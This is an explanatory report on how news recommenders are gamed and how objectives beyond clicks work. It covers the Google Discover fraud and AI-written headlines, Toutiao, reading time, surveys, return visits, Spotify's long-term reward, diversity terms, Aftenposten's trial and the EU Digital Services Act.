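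In April 2026, Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues described a different abuse in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, a fraud they named Pushpaganda. Its operators used AI to write alarming or enticing articles, such as reports of a $1,390 tax deposit, for 113 domains and got them into Google's feeds. Visitors saw a request to allow notifications. Those who agreed later received fake arrest warrants, false bank alerts and messages that imitated missed calls from their mothers. Clicking these led to more of the operators' pages, some of which kept loading advertisements in background tabs.

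At its peak, the scheme generated about 240 million bid requests in a week. A bid request offers one advertising space to buyers, and a single visitor can trigger many of them, so the figure measures the scale of the fraud rather than the number of victims. The campaign began in India and spread to countries including the United States, Australia, Canada, South Africa and the UK, according to The Hacker News (2026).

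Abel and colleagues work for HUMAN, a company that sells protection against such fraud. They could not tell whether the operators had paid for placement in the feed or manipulated the ranking. If they paid, the failure lay in Google's checks on advertisers, and we can learn little about recommendations from it. Google told the researchers that it had deployed a fix for this kind of content.

The problem persisted in November 2026, when Google removed nine French sites from Discover. Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the French site Next, puts their combined share at about 2 per cent of the articles Discover served in France. Three belonged to the magazine publisher Reworld Media, and four, run by a subcontractor, used the web addresses of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. If the account is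 right, a trusted name did not guarantee quality either, since established publishers can also profit from cheap articles.

At a conference in Zurich on 4 December 2026, Google said it had brought signals from its search engine into Discover to detect "AI slop", its term for low-quality content that spammers mass-produce with generative AI. Its slides also described an eligibility gate that filters out sites for breaking its policies or failing a quality check. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* that a year earlier Google had described Discover as only minimally aligned with search ranking. He suspects that Discover's articles are often too new for many of the signals search relies on.

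Google reported that complaints and negative reactions to items in the feed "decreased substantially" after the change, but the slide gave no figures. A fall in complaints suggests that readers saw less content they recognised as rubbish, but a reader who believes a false pension story has no reason to complain about it. Independent counts of false stories before and after the change would be better evidence.

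### When the platform writes the clickbait

In December 2025, The Verge's *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* reported that Google was also replacing the headlines of real articles with short AI-written ones for some Discover users. An Ars Technica headline had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to be priced like a console. Google changed it to "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article revealed no price. Google also gave a 9to5Google article advising readers not to buy a faster wireless charger the headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which 9to5Google calls false.

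The publisher's name appeared beside the new headline, and readers had to tap "See more" to see a notice that AI had generated something, so they could easily blame the newsroom for it. The Decoder notes that under Google's own rules for Discover, publishers should avoid clickbait.

Google at first called its AI replacements for news headlines a small experiment. By January 2026, it was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", according to *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026). Hollister was still seeing many misleading headlines. Two weeks later, Google announced an update meant to reduce clickbait.

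The claim about satisfaction may be true even if headlines mislead readers. If Google measured clicks, a headline promising a price would do well whether or not the article contained one. If it asked people whether they liked the feed, many would have read only the headline and would not know it was wrong. A useful test would show people one version or the other, then ask what they believed the article said and whether it contained what they expected.

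Rewritten headlines also interfere with the signals a recommender learns from. If Discover treats clicks on them like any others, a publisher gains or loses standing because of words it didn't write, and has less reason to spend time on an accurate headline. Columbia Journalism Review describes a similar trial in Google's search results.

Later changes affect publishers' income more directly. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, June 2026) reported that Google had begun replacing some links in Discover with AI-written summaries of related stories. *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) describes a test of a button that opens an AI overview instead of the publisher's page. In the pension example, halving the visits would cut the revenue from the reporter's article from £300 to £150, against a cost of £400, while the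 invented article would still make £149. A general fall in traffic therefore hurts expensive reporting first, even if both articles rank as before.

### Toutiao and the Chinese regulators

Chinese regulators were earlier than most in confronting a news recommender over its content. ByteDance's app Jinri Toutiao became one of the country's most popular news services by personalising its feed based on readers' behaviour. In December 2017, the internet regulator in Beijing accused it of spreading pornographic and vulgar material, and Toutiao suspended several of its sections for 24 hours. In April 2018, app stores removed it for three weeks on the authorities' orders, and ByteDance had to permanently close a popular app for jokes and comic videos. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

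More reviewers can remove content that the ranking promotes, but publishers still have the same incentive to produce it. The case also gives little evidence that the feed failed its readers. "Vulgar" was the government's judgement, and many people were fond of the joke app. The authorities wanted Toutiao to promote official values as well as remove smut.

National rules in force since March 2022 forbid recommenders designed to make people addicted or spend too much, and ban the use of algorithms to fake likes, comments or reshares. Services must let users switch off personalised recommendations. The rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", which gives the state more influence over the news people see.

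### Telling a bad objective from a weak spam filter

If every publisher were open about who it is and every click came from an interested reader, Facebook's problem would remain, because BuzzFeed's post and the people arguing beneath it were genuine. The fault was in giving a comment 30 points whatever it said. The staged clicks, hijacked domains and fake arrest warrants in Discover would disappear, so those are failures of spam control.

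A better filter would have kept out the false pension stories, but honest publishers would still have competed for the same readers by writing the most alarming accurate headlines they could. Facebook's policy of demoting posts that goad people into commenting had the same limitation, because a divisive article can start an argument even when the publisher doesn't ask for comments.

Manach says operators hope to earn thousands of dollars a day from a successful article. If a site costs $100 to set up and earns $2,000 on its first day, its owner profits even if Google removes it the next morning, and can spend some of that profit on another domain. A filter therefore has to work before an article spreads, when the recommender has the least data on it. Withholding advertising income until a new site passes a review would reduce the incentive to create such sites, even if the filter is imperfect.

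Changing the objective affects every article, including those from respectable publishers, but it may reduce engagement. When Kuaishou cut the exposure of content farms, viewing time didn't fall, which suggests that the loss can be small. Facebook stopped the broader change to reshares because it feared a larger loss.

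## Other objectives and how well they work

Working recommenders have used reading time, survey answers, return visits, variety and editors' judgements of importance as alternatives to clicks and comments. Most are added to the ranking as an extra term in a weighted sum, so their effect depends on the weight as well as the measure.

### Reading time

Reading time can separate articles people read from articles they open and abandon. In the earlier example, 40 in 1,000 viewers click on article A, about a rent law, and 100 in 1,000 click on article B, about an actor. Suppose those who click spend an average of 90 seconds on A and 15 on B. If a recommender multiplies the probability of a click by the expected reading time, A scores 3.6 seconds per showing and B scores 1.5, so A ranks first.

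Measuring reading time in raw seconds favours long articles, and people read at different speeds on phones and computers. In 2014, researchers at Yahoo proposed comparing each visit with the usual time for the same kind of content and device. *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (Blank and Xu, 2016) announced that Facebook's News Feed would predict both whether someone would click on an article and how long they would then spend on it. Facebook started counting once the page had loaded. It used a simpler correction than Yahoo's, applying a threshold so that long articles would not gain an accidental advantage. The company already took account of people who clicked on an article and came straight back.

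Facebook made the change because ratings it collected from thousands of people every day showed that people wanted to see some stories they would never like or comment on, such as reports of a serious current event. In *What Does Facebook’s Latest Algorithm Change Mean for Publishers?*, Ingram (2016) expected the change to hurt clickbait but thought it too early to say whether it would reward serious journalism. Facebook published no results with the announcement and told publishers that most would see little difference.

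Holzleitner and colleagues review a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app, which found that low-quality articles often had a high click-through rate but that people were less likely to read them to the end.

Reading time is a poor measure of articles that answer a question. A reader may find a polling station's opening hours in ten seconds but spend a minute failing to find a fact that another article's headline promised. Publishers can also increase reading time by putting the key fact in the last paragraph. Giving equal credit to every read above a threshold limits this advantage, but an excellent long article then scores no higher than an adequate one that reaches the threshold.

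### Asking readers and predicting their answers

Platforms can use surveys to ask users about value directly, but few people answer them. In April 2021, Facebook said it would make more use of direct feedback in its News Feed (Benton, 2021, *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want*). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one of the better documented systems of this kind, now used in Facebook's short-video service, Reels.

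Each day the service asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or no and weight the answers to correct for some kinds of people responding less often than others. They train a small model to predict the answer for any viewer and video. Its inputs include facts about the video and the main ranking system's predictions of likes, viewing and other behaviour. The predicted answer becomes another term in the final score, which modestly boosts videos with a high prediction and demotes those with a low one.

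Meta's new model identifies matches better than its earlier rules of thumb, but it is still often wrong. Viewers agreed with 48.3 per cent of the matches identified by the old rules and 63.2 per cent of those identified by the new model. In a live test with more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. These results suggest that the old ranking had been missing videos that were better for both satisfaction and engagement.

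The results of surveying readers depend on the question. Asking readers about their interests could favour political articles they already agree with, as re-ranking by stated preference did in the 2023 Twitter audit. A publisher could instead ask whether an article told the reader something useful, but readers often can't judge whether it was accurate.

Predicting satisfaction from engagement also limits what the prediction can correct. If two articles attract the same behaviour from the same people, and the model's other inputs don't distinguish them, the model will predict the same satisfaction for both. Meta lists bias in survey sampling and poor service to people with little history among its unsolved problems.

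*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) suggests that these difficulties are common. It summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven major platforms. They saw much unrealised potential in signals such as surveys, but also described serious technical barriers, including scarce or poor-quality data and complicated trade-offs.

### How many clicks a glad reader is worth

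Even with perfect survey data, a publisher has to decide how much satisfaction should count. Per 1,000 showings, article A gets 40 clicks and leaves 32 readers glad, while B gets 100 clicks and leaves 20 glad. Suppose the recommender uses

score = clicks + w × glad readers

A then scores 40 + 32w and B scores 100 + 20w, so A scores higher when w is greater than 5.

| Weight (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
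|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | B |
| 2 | 104 | 140 | B |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| 8 | 296 | 260 | A |

Choosing A means giving up 60 clicks to gain 12 glad readers. Data can inform that choice. If each click earns a penny in advertising and each glad reader brings in another three pence through later visits, a publisher that cares only about income would set w at 3 and show B. A public broadcaster might consider a glad reader worth ten clicks and show A. The two could agree on every fact about the articles and still rank them differently because they have different goals.

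The operator also has to allow for prediction errors when setting the weight. A model trained on few survey answers usually makes predictions close to the average. If its predictions for both articles are halfway between the true values and their average of 26 glad readers, it predicts 29 for A and 23 for B. The difference shrinks from 12 to 6, so w must exceed 10 for A to be shown. An operator that keeps the weight at 8 will show B, although it would have shown A with perfect information. Adding a satisfaction term can therefore change the recommendations much less than the operator would expect from its weight.

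*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a deployed method that learns the weights automatically. It tries different combinations and estimates which will do most for a chosen overall goal, such as long-term retention. This replaces guesswork about w with evidence, but somebody still has to choose the goal. If the goal is retention, and readers return equally often whether or not they are glad, nothing in the data will favor giving gladness any weight.

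### Return visits and subscriptions

Return visits seem a better guide to value than clicks because a reader who feels cheated can stay away. The two measures can change independently, as Google News found in the live test of its 2010 hybrid recommender. The recommended stories drew 30 per cent more clicks but took them from other parts of the page, so the site's overall CTR did not rise. People still visited 14 per cent more often.

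It is hard to connect a user's return to one recommendation. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a very large platform. Only about 2.3 per cent became frequent visitors within five months. In a sample covering a longer period, this change took a median of 14 weeks.

Subscriptions are even harder to use as an objective. Suppose 1 per cent of subscribers cancel each month and a better recommender would reduce that to 0.95 per cent. A reliable one-month test would need about 600,000 subscribers in each group. A year-long test would need only about 53,000 in each group, because the difference would accumulate. Aftenposten has 175,000 online subscribers, so it could use cancellations to judge a recommender over a year, but not to decide which article to show next.

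Companies therefore look for earlier signs that people will keep coming back. DRN's activeness score rewarded returns within about a day. The Google researchers found that the time between visits to the home page was among the best predictors of who would become a frequent visitor. They multiplied an item's reward by 11 if the person consumed it, came back to the home page within a set time and consumed something else properly. In live tests of this reward, people visited more often, and most of the increase came from infrequent visitors.

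Another approach is to ask people whether they expect to return. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked viewers of a video how likely they were to come back for more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers. These answers predicted next-day returns better than engagement did, and better than answers about whether the video was worth the viewer's time. In a 14-day live test, using predictions of these answers in ranking improved both retention and engagement.

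When the researchers compared people's average answers for each type of content, the two questions had a correlation of only 0.63. Expecting to return evidently differs from finding something worthwhile. A company that picks the question that better predicts whether people return is putting its own goal ahead of the closest measure it has of the viewer's own judgment.

### How Spotify rewards listening over two months

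Spotify has published an unusually clear example of a long-term reward. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system that recommends podcasts people have not tried before. It ranks them by

score = probability of listening × (1 + predicted return days)

The second quantity is the number of days in roughly the next two months on which the person would return to the podcast. For example, a true-crime series with a 10 per cent chance of a first listen and 2 return days would score 0.10 × (1 + 2), or 0.30. A daily news podcast with a 5 per cent chance and 11 return days would score 0.05 × (1 + 11), or 0.60. Spotify's system would recommend the news podcast, whereas a system that predicts only the first listen would recommend the crime series.

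The system predicts return days from people who discovered the same podcast more than 60 days ago, wherever in the app they found it, so it doesn't have to wait two months after each recommendation to learn. This method assumes that recommendations affect future listening mainly through the podcast itself. Detecting the effect of one recommendation on everything a person does would need far more data. Maystre and colleagues compare it to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health.

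In one test, each user saw a single recommendation at the top of the home screen, drawn from a small set of podcasts that editors had chosen. Among users whose recommendation depended on the method used, the long-term score led to fewer first listens. But over the next 60 days, they spent 81 per cent more time with the recommended podcast and listened to it on 32 per cent more days. In a nine-week test of a whole row of recommendations, the score had a smaller effect on total podcast listening, which was 1.7 per cent higher in the eighth week.

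The tests show that short-term ranking was a poor way to find podcasts people would stick with, but not how much listeners benefited. Maystre and colleagues describe their aim as helping people form satisfying "listening habits", but the reward counts a day of listening the same whether the programme is a favourite or is played out of routine. A daily podcast also has more chances to add return days than an investigative series with one episode a month.

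In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people don't return if the net value of a visit to them is negative, so rewarding returns is safer than rewarding session length. But they return whether that value is 2.0 or 0.2, and someone who opens an app without thinking may return even when it is negative.

A podcast can gather two months of data, but most news articles are out of date within days, so a newspaper would have to predict return visits to a columnist, a subject or a series instead of a single article. Such a score would favour the morning briefing over a one-off investigation, even if the investigation was the reason someone subscribed.

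### Rewarding variety

A diversity term raises the score of an article that differs from what a reader has already seen. The Google researchers tried one in their live recommender. They measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when someone's reading is spread more evenly over more topics:

diversity = −Σ p × ln p

new reward = old reward × e^(5 × change in diversity)

Here p is each topic's share of what the person consumed in the previous two weeks. Suppose a reader has opened eight politics articles and two on sport, which gives a diversity of 0.50. Opening a science article would raise it to 0.76, so the system multiplies the reward for that article by 3.7. Another politics article would lower diversity slightly, so the system multiplies its reward by 0.88. An article the reader ignores gets no reward, even if it would raise diversity.

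With this reward, people consumed more topics, and both visits and a company measure of enjoyment improved. The gains grew during the experiment. Variety and engagement can therefore support each other, at least on a platform where the previous system focused too much on familiar topics.

The formula would give the same boost to a horoscope as to a science article, provided each was new to the reader. It also ignores differences within a topic, so a reader could get ten subjects from one political viewpoint. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) tries to capture some of that difference with frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. An article on immigration might present it as an economic or a security question. On recorded data from the American broadcaster NPR and from Ekstra Bladet, recommendations made with a stronger diversity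 setting contained more frames that readers had not met before.

The effect was larger at NPR, where readers' histories contained an average of 3.8 frames, than at Ekstra Bladet, where the average was 11.8. A publisher should therefore check how varied people's reading already is before making recommendations less relevant to add variety. The test used old data, so it can't show whether readers would have opened the unfamiliar articles.

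The Dutch newspaper FD tested a related idea live in 2019, giving more weight to recent articles for some readers. Those readers got newer and more diverse recommendations, with no significant loss of accuracy. The test lasted only ten days and involved about 1,100 readers, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

### What controlled personalisation changed at Aftenposten

Aftenposten's trial combined several of these aims at a traditional newspaper. Editors placed some articles by hand, and the algorithm filled the remaining slots from a pool they chose. The pool had to include a minimum number of certain kinds of article, such as opinion pieces, and editors could override the rules for placement.

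The trial began on 30 November 2023 and covered mobile readers who had subscribed for at least two months. The personal score raised CTR by 14.6 per cent and also affected variety and reading after the click. The next table shows these effects, excluding articles that editors placed by hand.

| Measure | Old formula | With personal score |
|---|---|---|
| Different articles shown per day | 142 | 245 |
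| Different articles clicked per day | 128 | 229 |
| Inequality between sections, articles shown | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Inequality between sections, clicks | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Clicks abandoned almost at once | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Seconds spent per click | 103.4 | 105.1 |

The inequality figures are Gini indices, which are 0 when every section gets the same number and approach 1 when one section gets nearly all. The personal score moved reading in the direction the newspaper wanted on every measure of variety, though the change in clicks was small. The number of abandoned clicks does not suggest that clickbait increased.

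Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that subscribers will be better informed in the long term, but the evidence for that is weaker because most of the diversity measures describe readers as a group. Suppose two readers each see eight articles on politics and two on sport. If personalisation then gives one of them ten articles on politics and the other ten on sport, the group's reading is split equally between the topics, but each person's has become narrower. The share of clicks on popular articles is averaged over individual readers, but it measures the popularity of what they read rather than its variety.

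The mix of sections also changed in a way the inequality index can't measure. Among the articles on readers' screens, Oslo news fell from the third most common section to the eighth, politics dropped out of the top ten and football entered it. The articles that editors placed by hand may have made up for this. But a newspaper that wants to inform citizens would need to check which topics its readers see less of, as well as whether the overall mix is more varied.

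The trial did not measure cancellations, and it tested only one weight for personal relevance. Still, it is good evidence that a small amount of collaborative filtering can reduce popularity bias when the alternative relies heavily on popularity, as the old formula did.

Few live tests in news have been published. In another recent one, which Microsoft ran for a week in 2026, daily use rose slightly even though the language model's reward did not include clicks. POPROX, a research service that sends people daily newsletters of Associated Press articles, could make such tests more common. Its readers have agreed to take part in studies, so researchers can observe what they click and ask them about it.

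### Weighted sums and reserved places

A recommender can use a journalist's rating of importance as a term in the score or in a rule that the score can't override. Aftenposten does both. The term alone might not be enough, because other terms in the score can outweigh it.

Suppose a report on contaminated water gets the maximum of 100 for both recency and news value but only 10 each for popularity, past CTR and personal relevance. Under the newspaper's formula it scores 28, well below the celebrity story from the first section, which scores 53. To reverse the order by changing the weights, the newspaper would have to raise the combined weight of recency and news value from 20 per cent to more than 47 per cent. That would also push up every other recent article rated high for news value, including ones that few people need to see.

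An editor can put the water report in a reserved place regardless of its predicted clicks and leave the rest of the page as it was. Reserved places can prevent an engagement score from burying a major story, but readers may still skip it, and misleading headlines can still appear elsewhere on the page.

A weighted sum is better suited to the many ordinary choices between articles such as A and B. It lets the recommender give up a few clicks for a large gain in satisfaction, but not many clicks for a tiny one. A rule that reserves a place for a story doesn't include that comparison, so editors have to judge whether the loss of clicks is too large each time they use the place. If the reserved story gets 1 click per 100 showings where another would have got 5, the newspaper loses 4,000 clicks for every 100,000 showings.

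Another kind of constraint limits which articles can be recommended at all. This suits hoaxes and spam, since a sufficiently popular hoax can outweigh any fixed penalty in a weighted sum but can't be recommended if it is excluded. The 2021 study in Japan tested such a limit in a very large live experiment, allowing only high-quality articles into some readers' personalised recommendations. The restriction increased sales from the advertisements that the app shows between articles, including among readers interested mainly in entertainment and for all but two types of advertisement. Excluding poor articles can evidently pay for itself, although the result concerns advertising and not what people learned.

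Editors' judgements can also fail. Editors may overrate stories that interest people like themselves, or miss something that matters to a minority of readers. If a higher rating brings more traffic, journalists have a reason to inflate the ratings of their own work, so Holzleitner and colleagues recommend regular monitoring to stop staff from manipulating the system. Editors also can't review every post on a platform the size of X, so software or outside ratings would have to define the pool of posts to recommend from.

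Reserving places for certain articles or limiting the pool of candidates also leaves an RL system with most of its incentive to change readers' preferences, because it can still choose among the remaining articles. Removing that incentive requires changing the objective, for example by penalizing preference shifts.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once regulators have designated them as very large, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. All online platforms except those run by small companies must explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language. The very large ones must also assess and reduce risks to civic debate and media freedom.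 These duties are aimed at services that distribute other people's content, so they generally do not cover a newspaper's recommendations of its own articles.

The rule on profiling limits the data that one version of the feed can use, but it doesn't restrict what the feed optimises for. A platform could comply by ranking posts by their popularity among all users. Aftenposten's old formula had no personal score but still gave most weight to clicks. A feed without profiling can therefore favour misleading headlines for the same reason as a personalised one.

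Experiments on existing platforms give some idea of what such an option might do, although they tested chronological feeds and not the law itself. Switching the algorithm off had little or no detectable effect on the opinions of Facebook, Instagram or X users, but switching it on changed the opinions of X users. An alternative feed may therefore make more difference to people who use it from the start than to those who switch to it later.

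The Act doesn't require platforms to use a feed without profiling as the default. Before the X experiment, most participants used the algorithmic feed even though the chronological one was available.
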